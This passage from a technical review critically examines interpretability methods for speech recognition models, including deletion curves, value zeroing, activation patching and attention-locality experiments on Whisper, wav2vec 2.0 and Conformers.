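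Redundant cues also allow models to reach the same answer from different parts of a recording. Shen and colleagues suggest that speaker and gender models may use redundant cues spread over the whole recording. If so, part of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the models.

LIME samples its blanks at random and can give different scores for the same model, so its low agreement may be largely noise. The standard calculations of saliency and integrated gradients involve no random sampling. Sundararajan and colleagues note that both methods depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same scores. When integrated gradients disagree between two seeds, the networks must therefore differ somewhere between silence and the recording. But the difference may be in slopes too small to affect any answer,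 or in quiet versions of the recording that the model would never receive in practice.

A direct test would be to blank the stretches of speech that one model's scores rank highest and measure how much each model's performance drops. If it drops as much in the second model as in the first, the second also relies on those stretches, and its own scores failed to show it. If only the first model's performance drops, the models differ in which stretches they rely on. Running LIME twice on the same model would show how much of the disagreement between its scores for the two models is noise.

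High agreement wouldn't prove much by itself, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge by distinguishing reliability from validity. A method that always marked the loudest fifth of a recording would agree perfectly across seeds, regardless of which parts the models used.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Blanking the highest-scoring stretches is also the most common test of a single model's explanation. A deletion curve plots how the output degrades as frames are removed from the full recording, highest scores first. An insertion curve plots how the output recovers as frames are restored to a blank recording in the same order. If the ranking is good, both curves change quickly. These are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests described earlier, repeated for every possible amount of sound. Because the two curves test in both directions, as Mueller recommends, they can show whether a model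 needs both of two cues or only one, which Shapley values and LIME can't show.

Deletion produces the unnatural input discussed earlier, which Sundararajan and colleagues gave as a reason to judge attribution methods by their mathematical properties instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried to keep the altered input realistic. They masked the words that a method scored highest in a text classifier's input and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text meant to change the classifier's answer. They then recorded how many words they had to replace to change it, up to a limit of 50%. A low average means that the method found words that matter to the classifier.

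On two sets of film reviews, masking words in order of gradient size changed the model's answer after an average of 29% to 35% of the words, compared with 43% to 46% in random order. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear formula, did no better than random order. On news articles, no method had a clear advantage. The integrated gradients used only five steps, which may partly explain their poor results. Even so, the method that Shen and colleagues found most consistent in speech may not be the most faithful.

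Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, used deletion and insertion to evaluate LEAF-X, a method that turns cross-attention into a score for each frame. It gives more weight to heads that concentrate their attention:

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the head's attention weights, $T$ is the number of frames and $\tau$ is a setting, normally 1. In Whisper, which has 1,500 encoder vectors, a head has a weight of 1 if it attends to a single vector, 0.63 if it spreads its attention evenly over 15, and 0.31 if it spreads it evenly over 150, or three seconds. The method then combines the maps from successive layers. It multiplies each attention weight by its effect on the word's probability, and gives more weight to layers whose removal lowers that probability.

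These are some results for the large version of Whisper on LibriSpeech. Lower is better in the first two columns. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of random changes to the input, and overlap compares the highest-scoring frames with the word's position from forced alignment.

| Method | Deletion score | Infidelity | Overlap with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
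| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raw cross-attention | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| SaCo, another attention-based method | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Ranjan and colleagues estimate that the deletion score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, so LEAF-X's lead of 0.06 over SaCo may be chance. Its lead over LIME and SHAP is much larger. All the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and they can't be compared with those of other papers. In *SPES* (2024), for example, a higher deletion score is better. *SPES* explains recognisers by altering patches of the spectrogram, and it reports scores of 79.7 for coarse patches and 75.2 for fine ones, which fits the finding that larger blanks give clearer results.

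Ranjan and colleagues interpret their curves as support for improved faithfulness, "not as proof of full causal sufficiency". This caution is justified, because although LEAF-X intervenes in the model by removing layers, this tests which layers matter, not which moments of sound. Its scores, like attention weights, apply to encoder vectors and not directly to the sound. It also deliberately gives less weight to heads with broad attention, because these often reflect context rather than the sound of the word itself, but someone looking for distant context would want to keep them.

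The deletion score has a similar bias. For each piece of text $y_i$, it measures how much less likely that piece becomes when the top $k$ frames are blank:

$$\text{drop}_i(k) = \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) - \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X_{\text{without top } k})$$

The earlier text $y_{<i}$ stays as the model first produced it, so if an experimenter blanks the sound of *les*, the decoder can still get the plural from the spelling of the article. Blanking the sound of the noun removes nearly all the evidence for *livres*. A map that marks only the noun would therefore get an excellent score without showing what the final *s* depends on.

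A contrastive score asks a narrower question. It measures how each part of the recording affects the choice between two specific outputs, such as *livres* and *livre*:

$$\log p(\textit{livres} \mid y_{<i}, X) - \log p(\textit{livre} \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

When an attribution score contrasts two words that differ in grammatical number, the sound they share should largely cancel out, leaving whatever determines the number. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) used this kind of score to find out what determines grammatical gender in speech translation. Blanking between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram, starting with the highest-scoring regions, reversed the predicted gender in 37% to 47% of examples. Crediting the ranking with this effect requires knowing how often blanking a random region of the same size also reverses the gender. In the other examples, the translation model may have used cues spread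 over more of the recording or chosen the gender by default.

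## Interventions inside transformer speech models

Suppose an attention head gives one frame a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. The head multiplies each weight by the frame's value vector, and an output matrix transforms the result. If the transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, the contributions have lengths of

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

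The frame with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. To find out what passes from one time step to another, researchers can measure such contributions, remove them, or replace them with contributions from another recording.

### Attention norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each contribution:

$$\|\alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O\|$$

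Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to step $j$ when it computes step $i$, and $v^h_j W^h_O$ is the transformed value vector. In text models, very frequent and uninformative words often had high weights but short transformed vectors, so they contributed less than an attention map suggested.

A vector's norm contains no information about its direction. If two heads contribute vectors of norm 0.4 in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out, but their average norm is still 0.4. The norm also leaves out the rest of the layer. The residual connection may carry a vector with a much larger norm than anything attention adds, and the feed-forward network may amplify or suppress what attention adds.

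### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed a measure that covers the whole layer. Its authors are the same four researchers who ran the French homophone study. To find out how much step $i$ draws on step $j$ in one layer, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run the layer normally and record its output $\tilde{x}_i$ for step $i$.
2. Set the value vector of step $j$ to zero in every head, keeping all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
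3. Complete the layer's calculation, including the residual connections and the feed-forward network, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Compare the directions of the two outputs:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j})$$

The method zeroes value vectors rather than the layer's input vectors because changing an input would also change its query and key. The softmax would then redistribute the attention weights, so the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of losing one step's content from the effect of the new weights.

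For small changes, cosine distance grows with the square of the change, so value zeroing exaggerates differences between contributions. Suppose the earlier contributions of 0.08 and 0.4 point in the same direction, at right angles to a residual vector of length 5, with the feed-forward network ignored. Removing the larger contribution gives a distance of 0.0032, and removing the smaller one gives 0.00013, 25 times less. If the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the larger contribution gets 83% by attention norm and 96% by value zeroing.

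The researchers tested the method on three text models, mainly BERT, using sentences in which one cue word determines the form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [hidden] not disgust Anne", the plural *pictures* requires *do* rather than *does*. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on half of the 4,276 sentences.

The first test measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue word. Raw attention did worse than random scores, attention norms did much better, and value zeroing gave the cue the largest share. This mostly tests plausibility, but an accurate model must have used the cue somewhere, because it was the only evidence for the right answer.

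They next compared the cue's score in each layer with how well a probe could read singular or plural from the hidden word's vector. In the model without fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.65 for value zeroing, 0.52 for attention norms and 0.10 for raw attention. Gradient methods had correlations between −0.86 and −0.97. However, the probe's performance rose steadily through the layers, so any score that also rises with depth would correlate strongly with it.

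The third comparison replaced one word at a time with an "unknown word" marker and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the value zeroing scores, combined across layers, was 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. For attention norms, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.14. Value zeroing was the most faithful of the methods compared, but it still left much of the ranking unexplained.

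One reason may be that value zeroing measures the change in one layer's vector, not in the prediction, and the vector may change in a way that doesn't affect later layers. A score can also be low when the prediction does depend on the zeroed word. If the plural passes from *les* to *livres* in layer 10, the residual connection carries it to later layers, so zeroing *les* in layer 15 changes nothing, although the spelling still depends on the article. In upper layers, the value vector at *les* may also contain information about other words, so its score doesn't measure the effect of the article's sound alone.

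### Silent plurals in French

Mohebbi and colleagues adapted these methods to speech. They used French words like *livres*, which sounds the same in the singular and the plural, so a listener can tell its number only from another word, the cue. They searched for three constructions containing such words in the French test set of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. Of the 1,000 recordings they chose, 720 had an article and a noun, 257 a pronoun and a verb, and 23 an article, a noun and a verb.

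The experiments covered three sizes of Whisper and two encoder-only models with the wav2vec 2.0 design. Of the encoder-only models, XLSR-53 was pretrained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French. Both had 24 layers and were fine-tuned to transcribe French using CTC.

To score a whole word with value zeroing, they zeroed all of its frames together and averaged the effect over the target word's frames. This accounts for neighbouring frames within a word being similar. They then rescaled the scores to add up to 1 across the words in each sentence and recorded the cue word's share.

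In XLSR-53, the cue's share was highest in the middle layers, particularly layers 10, 12 and 15. In an untrained copy with random weights, it was low and nearly the same in every layer. In the encoder of Whisper medium, which also has 24 layers, the share was barely higher than in an untrained copy, except for a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24.

Whisper's decoder gave the cue a large share, mainly through self-attention over the text already generated. In *On y trouve un aéroport* ("There is an airport there"), the decoder's vector for *trouve* depended heavily on the written *On*. Attention norms and value zeroing gave largely similar results, although value zeroing gave the cue a larger share in the decoder, perhaps partly because of the squaring described above. Raw attention was nearly uniform and gave little information in any of the models.

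#### The number probe

Mohebbi and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether the target word was singular or plural. In both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue's share was also high. This is consistent with information about the article's number reaching the noun at that depth.

A probe for grammatical number was almost perfectly accurate on Whisper's decoder, but it was also very accurate on an untrained decoder. The probe could apparently identify the written word, whose spelling already marks it as singular or plural, so the result doesn't show that the decoder had computed grammatical number.

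In Whisper's encoder, accuracy rose gradually across layers, with a jump at layer 20 in the medium version. The encoder's vectors for the noun therefore contained some information about number, even though value zeroing showed little influence from the spoken cue in most layers. A separate test was needed to determine whether the decoder used that information.

#### Silence the article or blank it?

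For the encoder-only models, Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue word in the recording and measured how much less confident the model became in the correct target word. Confidence fell substantially. For Whisper, they could also replace the cue in the decoder's text with an "unknown word" marker:

| Change | Encoder-only models | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the spoken cue | Large drop | Little change |
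| Blank the written cue | Not possible | Large drop |
| Do both | Not possible | Similar large drop |

The last row tests whether Whisper used the spoken article as a backup for the written one. If it had, silencing the spoken article should have caused a larger drop once the written article was gone. The drop was similar, which suggests that the spoken article added little even without the written one.

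The experimenters kept Whisper's original transcript fixed, so silencing *les* couldn't change the article in the transcript and thereby affect the noun. The result therefore doesn't show that Whisper would spell *livres* correctly if *les* were missing from the audio.

The drop after blanking is also hard to interpret precisely, because an unknown-word marker in the middle of a sentence may disturb the decoder whatever word it replaces. Blanking an unrelated word would show how much damage the marker does alone. Replacing *les* with *le* would be better, because it changes the grammatical number without inserting a marker. The experiment also measured the model's confidence in the whole target word, whereas a contrastive score between *livres* and *livre* would isolate the choice of number.

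The study used only recordings in which all five models had transcribed both the cue and the target correctly, so the results can't explain errors. The models may also have transcribed some targets correctly without using the cue, since a model that writes the singular by default gets every singular noun right.

Mohebbi and colleagues list the single cue per target as a limitation, but some of their examples may have more than one cue. In *les enfants*, the linking *z* between the words also marks the plural, and silencing the article may leave part of that *z* audible. In the pronoun examples, *ils* sounds different from *il* only when a linking *z* joins it to a following vowel, as in *ils ignorent*. That *z* falls at the boundary with the verb, so the effect of silencing the cue depends on where forced alignment put the boundary.

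### Activation patching

Activation patching exchanges information between recordings instead of removing it, as silencing and zeroing do. An experimenter runs the model on two recordings and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the first recording again with one vector replaced by the corresponding vector from the second. If the output switches to that of the second recording, the inserted vector carried enough of the difference between the recordings to change the result. When the recordings differ in only one respect, the experimenter can trace that difference through the network.

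*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study how wav2vec 2.0 handles assimilation, a common change in English pronunciation. In *clean pan*, the lips close early for the *p*, so the *n* often sounds like an *m*. People who hear "cleam pan" still understand *clean* because they undo the change, which is called compensation.

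A *p* can turn the *n* before it into an *m*, so "clean pan" can come out as "cleam pan", but the *s* of *spoon* can't do this. The phone after the *m* should therefore help a listener decide whether to hear the *m* as an *n*. If the model only corrected non-words to the nearest real word, it would write *clean* equally often for "cleam pan" and "cleam spoon".

Pouw and colleagues tested this with 16 words, each in three contexts and three carrier sentences. The model compensated more often when the next phone could have caused the change. It still compensated in 40% of cases when the next phone could not, which suggests that it relied partly on knowledge of words. Familiar word pairs can't fully explain the results, because the model correctly wrote *mad brother* for "mab brother" even though the pair never occurred in its fine-tuning data.

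They then used cases in which both pronunciations were real words. "A quick rum picks you up" might contain *run* with an assimilated *n*, but "a quick rum does you good" can't. The model still compensated more often when the next phone allowed it, but much less often overall than in the earlier cases. Adding "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" before the sentence made *run* more likely to a human listener but had no such effect on the model. On average, the model gave the underlying consonant a probability of 0.14 with that kind of context and 0.17 with silence instead.

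#### From the next phone to the previous word

When the model transcribed a spoken *m* as *n*, probes trained on TIMIT identified an *m* in the early and middle layers and an *n* in the last ones. When it transcribed the sound as *m*, they identified an *m* in every layer. The final layers are close to the model's output, so the change there may largely reflect the letter it writes. The change also doesn't show where the information came from.

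To find out, Pouw and colleagues compared "thim packet", which the model had transcribed as *thin packet*, with "thim leaflet", which it had transcribed as *thim leaflet*. They reran "thim leaflet" and replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward network at a time with its output from "thim packet". After each swap, they measured

$$p(\textit{n}) - p(\textit{m})$$

at the frame where the model had written the *m*. A positive value meant that the transcript changed from *thim* to *thin*.

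They made each swap at several positions: a single frame, seven frames around a phone (about 140 milliseconds), or a whole word, in either *thim* or the word after it. These were the main results:

| Replaced component | Position where the swap changed *m* to *n* |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks, layers 1 to 5 | The first phone of *packet* or *leaflet* |
| Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5 | The word *thim* |
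| Value vectors of those two heads | The first phone of *packet* or *leaflet* |
| Feed-forward networks, layers 6 to 12 | The word *thim* |

Replacing one frame of the next word in the early feed-forward networks was not enough to change how the model spelled the consonant before it. Replacing the whole word had no more effect than replacing its first phone, both in these networks and in the heads' value vectors. The spelling therefore depended on the next word's first phone, and the difference between *p* and *l* was enough to change it.

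The results also suggest that early layers process the *p*, the two heads carry information about it to *thim*, and later layers turn the *m* into an *n*. Each feed-forward network processes one time step at a time, so the early ones can only prepare information at the *p*, and attention has to move it to *thim*. They can't write the cue directly into the frames of *thim*, contrary to what Pouw and colleagues suggest.

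The detailed evidence comes from one word pair in which the model's decision was not very stable. In the two other carrier sentences, the model transcribed "thim leaflet" as *thin leaf let* and *then leaflet*. If the model was already close to writing *n*, a small change could have flipped the result. When Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on several other examples, the feed-forward networks behaved consistently, but the important attention heads differed between examples.

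They also describe swaps in only one direction. Putting vectors from "thim packet" into "thim leaflet" tests whether a component is enough to produce the *n*. Swapping the other way would test whether the model needs that component to produce it.

### Layers and time steps

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied patching to the large version of Whisper and to Qwen2-Audio, which connects the same encoder to a language model. They replaced components in particular layers or heads but did not restrict the replacement to particular frames of sound.

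In one experiment, they synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect *white rice*. Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 cases, and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Glazer and colleagues then replaced activations with those that white noise had produced. The formula is

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

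where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the intervention. The correct word returned in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors. Changes to the encoder could correct 130 of them, and changes to the decoder 126.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains contextual expectations as well as processing sound. That is plausible, since self-attention in the encoder can combine *white* with the next word. But noise could also disturb the model enough to switch it from one similar-sounding word to another. Applying the same patches to sentences the model transcribed correctly would show how often they introduce errors. The experiment also doesn't identify which earlier word created the expectation. Patching only the frames of *white* could test whether that word did.

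Their other experiment examined 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of cross-attention, self-attention or the feed-forward network with its output from a clean recording, or set it to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect.

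In a repetitive transcript, the output of self-attention in layer 18 stayed large throughout the repetition, while the output of cross-attention peaked early and then declined. Without the intervention, this difference would have made self-attention look important. Glazer and colleagues suggest that a breakdown in cross-attention starts the repetition and self-attention only reflects it. However, replacing self-attention in one layer may have failed to stop the repetition because other layers could perform the same function.

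These experiments show which parts of the network influence an output, but not how far back in the audio that influence reaches. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) has the same limitation. It adds one vector to every time position in an encoder layer to stop Whisper from inventing words when nobody is speaking.

Some recent studies of audio-language models do patch individual positions, but in the text. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) used a model fine-tuned to state when an event occurs in a recording. It paired questions about two different events in the same recording and swapped the model's vectors for the question text between them. In early and middle layers, patching the phrase that named the event moved the answer towards that event's start time. Patching the last position of the question did so clearly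 only in the final layers. As in the "thim packet" experiment, the position that matters depends on the layer, so an unsuccessful patch at one layer doesn't rule out an influence at another.

Patching a single position can give a clearer result than patching all of them. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested how audio-language models use prosody, such as the melody that distinguishes a question from a statement. Patching only the answer position in a late layer moved the output in opposite directions when the two recordings swapped roles, as it should. Patching the same position in the first layer had almost no effect. Patching every position in the late layer could also move the output, but sometimes in the wrong direction.

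### Patching a recurrent network

Nearly all of this work concerns Transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) is a rare study of a recurrent model, which predicts a mel-spectrogram from signals recorded by electrodes in the brain. The model has a convolutional layer, followed by three bidirectional layers of gated recurrent units and a linear output layer. The signals came from one person who spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently, or imagined saying them.

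Researchers in one study replaced the recurrent layers' output for an imagined sentence with the output for the same sentence spoken aloud, and measured the correlation between the predicted and real spectrograms. When they replaced a window covering a quarter of the sequence, the correlation rose most if the window was in the early to middle part. They then kept the spoken-aloud output only in that window and filled the rest with output from another example. The correlation was 0.462, compared with 0.398 for a randomly placed window of the same size.

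This result is weak evidence about memory. Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced the recurrent layers' output after those layers had run. Only a linear layer followed, so the change couldn't affect any later recurrent state. It also isn't entirely clear that the windows cover time, because the paper describes the sequence as 256-dimensional, and 256 is also the number of units in each direction.

After the full swap, all of the recurrent output comes from the spoken sentence, so the linear layer should produce exactly the prediction for that sentence. That prediction normally has a correlation of 0.752, but the paper reports 0.954 after the swap and doesn't explain the difference.

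To test memory, an experimenter would have to change the state in the middle of a recording and let the network continue. For example, two recordings could differ only in whether *le* or *les* comes before identical audio of *livres*. In an LSTM that runs only forwards, swapping every $c$ and $h$ vector between the recordings just before the noun must produce the other recording's output from then on, because all later audio is the same. Swapping only one layer's cell vector would be more informative, since it would show whether that layer carries enough information to change the spelling.

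### Redundant routes

A patch or a zeroed value can leave the output unchanged because later layers make up for the loss. Consider a model with two layers that can both pass a plural cue, $c = 1$, to the noun. The second layer adds the cue only if the first has not:

$$h_1 = c \qquad h_2 = h_1 + (1 - h_1)\,c$$

Normally $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$. If an experimenter sets the cue to zero in the first layer only, $h_1$ falls to 0, but the second layer restores $h_2$ to 1. Setting the cue to zero in the second layer only also leaves $h_2$ at 1. The final vector changes only if the experimenter sets the cue to zero in both layers.

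Value zeroing would give the first layer a high score and the second zero, though either layer can supply the plural. Researchers have found backup components in text models that behave somewhat like the second layer. Pouw and colleagues tested components one at a time and note that interactions between them still need study, so a head that had no effect in their swaps may still have been a backup.

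An experimenter can zero the value vectors of *les* in all layers at once and compare the probabilities of *livres* and *livre*. This would test the model's prediction rather than one layer's vector. Some information about the article could still remain, because in wav2vec 2.0 the convolution before the first Transformer layer may already have carried it to the noun's frames.

### The choice of replacement vector

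Zero is a convenient replacement, but it may be unlike any vector the model normally produces. Suppose the vector at an article is $(10, 1)$ for a plural and $(10, -1)$ for a singular, and a later unit computes

$$y = \max(0,\ v_1 - 9)$$

The unit ignores the second entry, which encodes grammatical number, so it outputs 1 for both the singular and plural vectors. Replacing the plural vector with zeros lowers the output to 0, which could look like evidence that the unit uses grammatical number. Replacing it with the singular vector correctly leaves the output at 1, as would replacing it with the average of the two vectors, $(10, 0)$.

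White noise is real input, but it changes almost everything about the speech. A clean recording keeps the activations closer to normal, although it may differ from the original in speaker, wording and timing. Another experiment by Glazer and colleagues shows that unfamiliar vectors can make a model produce strange output. They sent the output of an intermediate layer of Whisper's encoder straight to the decoder, skipping the layers above it. One sentence that began "Yes, I need repose" came out as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", and output from layers just below the top often made the decoder loop.

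A closely matched recording makes the result easier to interpret, but even "packet" and "leaflet" differ in most of their sounds. In French, an experimenter could attach the same recording of *livres* to *le* and *les*, then swap only the article's value vectors in every layer. If an encoder-only model then changed *livres* to *livre*, that would show that the information in those vectors determined the spelling. With Whisper, the experimenter would also have to swap the written article. In *Les livres sont rouges*, the verb also marks the plural, so the test would have to include it too.

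## Models retrained with attention removed, limited or supervised

To test whether a recogniser needs attention in its upper layers, researchers can train one without it and compare the error rates. An unchanged error rate shows that a network can do the task without that attention, but not what the original network used. The same limitation applies to the LSTMs that Tang and Glass trained on short chains.

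### Diagonality

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, proposed a score for how close attention stays to the current time step. For row $i$ of an attention map with $n$ steps, they define centrality as

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|}{\max(i-1,\; n-i)}$$

The numerator is the average distance between step $i$ and the steps that receive its weight. The denominator is the largest distance possible in that row. Diagonality is the average of $C_i$ over all rows. It is 1 if every step puts all its weight on itself and 0 if every step puts all its weight as far away as possible. Take this map for three steps:

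$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first row, the average distance is 0.2 and the largest possible distance is 2, so the centrality is 0.9. The middle row has an average distance of 0.5 out of a possible 1, so its centrality is 0.5. The last row's centrality is also 0.9, and the diagonality is the mean of the three, 0.77.

The scale is easy to misread, because a completely flat map doesn't score 0. For long recordings, its diagonality approaches

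$$\tfrac{5}{4} - \ln 2 \approx 0.56$$

The score also depends on the length of the recording, since a fixed distance is a smaller share of a longer recording. Ten seconds of speech at 40 milliseconds per step is 250 steps. A head that always put its weight ten steps away would have a diagonality of 0.94 on that recording, although ten steps is longer than the average word in the French recordings of Mohebbi and colleagues. A head that only carried plural information from an article to the next noun could therefore get a nearly perfect diagonality score.

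### Feed-forward layers in place of attention

The baseline recogniser of Zhang and colleagues has a 12-layer Transformer encoder and a 6-layer decoder. Average diagonality rose from 0.575 in the lowest encoder layer, about the value for a flat attention map, to 0.925 in the top one. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the lower layers may already gather all the context the network needs. If so, feed-forward layers, which process each time step separately, could replace the upper layers.

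They trained such networks on 81 hours of newspaper text read aloud and on 260 hours of telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus. The first two columns of results are character error rates on the newspaper test sets, and the last two are word error rates on telephone speech:

| Attention layers | Feed-forward layers above them | eval92 | dev93 | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
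| 12 | 0 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 1 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

Replacing the top two attention layers made almost no difference, but replacing a third raised the error rate on every test set. Removing the top two layers also made recognition worse, as the last row shows. The recogniser therefore benefits from processing at the top, but that processing doesn't have to move information between time steps. The paper gives one error rate per network, so differences of 0.1 points may be due to chance.

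Every network in the table has at least nine attention layers with access to the whole recording, so the experiment doesn't measure how much context the task requires. It does show which layers have to mix time steps.

The baseline's top layers may also have been useful. On a recording of 250 steps, a diagonality of 0.925 corresponds to an average attention distance of about 13 steps, or half a second. To find out whether the baseline used the information those layers gathered from other steps, an experimenter would have to make their attention maps purely diagonal without retraining the model.

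Diagonality also didn't predict exactly which layers were replaceable. Layer 11, which a feed-forward layer could replace, scored 0.832, while layers 7 and 8 both scored 0.843. Zhang and colleagues suggested replacing layers 7, 8, 11 and 12 and keeping attention in layers 9 and 10, but left this for later work.

### Pruning heads and replacing the diagonal ones

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, removed individual attention heads instead of whole layers. They used MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT that takes a mel-spectrogram as input. Their best method scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the training loss with respect to that output. They removed the heads with the lowest scores, trained the remaining network for 25,000 steps, and repeated. With a third of its heads left, the model worked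 as well as before for phone recognition and speaker identification.

The average diagonality of the full model was about 0.64. Lin and colleagues call this high, though it is not far above the 0.56 of a flat map. The average rose as they removed more heads. They attribute the rise to the surviving heads becoming more diagonal during the training between rounds, though pruning the least diagonal heads would also raise the average. Because heads can change during retraining, those of a pruned and retrained model are poor evidence of what the same heads did in the original.

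Lin and colleagues then tried two replacements for the most diagonal heads, again training the rest of the network after each round:

- An identity matrix, which gives each time step all of its own weight, made phone recognition about 2 to 3% worse than ordinary head pruning.
- A convolution over 21 frames, ten on each side of the current one, did about as well as ordinary pruning.

An identity matrix moves nothing between frames, whereas a convolution mixes neighbouring frames using the same weights at every moment. The diagonal heads had evidently contributed some local mixing, which fixed weights could do as well as attention weights computed from the sound. Diagonal heads are thus replaceable in this model if something else still mixes nearby frames. They can be important when a model is not retrained. In the self-supervised Transformers that Yang, Liu and Lee studied, removing the heads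 with the most diagonal attention did more damage than removing the global or vertical ones.

### Sharing maps between layers

Shim, Choi and Sung (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, objected that diagonality gives little information about non-diagonal heads. They trained a 16-layer Conformer on LibriSpeech with CTC and found two kinds of attention, which they call linguistic and phonetic localization. Upper layers mostly attended to nearby frames (linguistic), and lower layers attended to similar sounds anywhere in the recording (phonetic).

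To measure the phonetic kind, they compared the weight that frames of one phone $p$ give to frames of another phone $q$ with the weight that a flat map would give:

$$P[p,q] = \frac{T}{|C_p|\,|C_q|} \sum_{i \in C_p} \sum_{j \in C_q} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $C_p$ and $C_q$ are the sets of frames that belong to phones $p$ and $q$, and $T$ is the total number of frames. Suppose a recording of 100 frames has ten frames of *s* and five of *z*, and each *s* frame puts a total weight of 0.1 on the *z* frames. The score is then $(100/50) \times 1 = 2$, twice what a flat map would give. The score for a phone's attention to itself leaves out frames from the same occurrence, since a diagonal map would otherwise inflate it.

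In the lower layers, attention weights were high between phones made in similar ways, such as *b* and *p*, or *m* and *n*. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying phones rose from 53.8% before the first attention layer to 81.7% after the eighth, then declined. Shim and colleagues infer that the lower layers even out differences in pronunciation by comparing similar sounds. The rise in accuracy fits this account, but the convolution and feed-forward processing in each layer could also have produced it.

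They tested the two kinds of attention by training new models in which consecutive layers share one attention map. Each layer still has its own value vectors, so it can move different information along the same routes. These are some of the word error rates:

| Layers that share a map | Heads per map | Easier test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Four groups of 4 | 8 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
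| Lowest 4, next 4, top 8 | 4 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| Lowest 8, next 4, top 4 | 4 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Lowest 8, top 8 | 4 | 3.6% | 8.7% |

A model with four different attention maps did as well as one with sixteen and was nearly twice as fast on 30-second recordings. Sharing one map among the lowest eight layers did more harm than sharing one among the top eight. Shim and colleagues take this as a sign that phonetic attention needs more variety, but the evidence is thin because the two arrangements differed by 0.4 points on the harder test set and not at all on the easier one.

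The Conformer's convolutions may also explain why the upper layers tolerate sharing attention maps. Attention in these layers is mostly short-range, and each convolution covers 31 frames, or about 1.2 seconds, so it could supply nearby information that a shared map misses. Shim and colleagues consider the convolutions too short to gather long-range information and so to affect their analysis, but this explanation depends only on short-range information.

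### Local attention in speech translation

Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, studied models that translate English speech directly into German, Spanish or Italian text. They measured the norm of each time step's contribution to itself and to every other step, and included the residual connection, which attention norms usually leave out. About 65% of the total contribution came from the step itself, although translation might seem to need more context than transcription because word order and meaning matter more.

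They used these contributions to choose an attention window for each encoder layer. They widened each window from the diagonal until a long run of more distant diagonals all had an average contribution below 0.01. For German, the windows grew from 5 steps in layer 4 to 21 in layer 12, while the average recording had 166 steps. The windows left out 13% to 23% of the contributions in each of these layers. The lowest three layers kept full attention because their local patterns were weaker.

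They then trained new models with these windows, using five random seeds per language. Quality is in BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation (higher is better):

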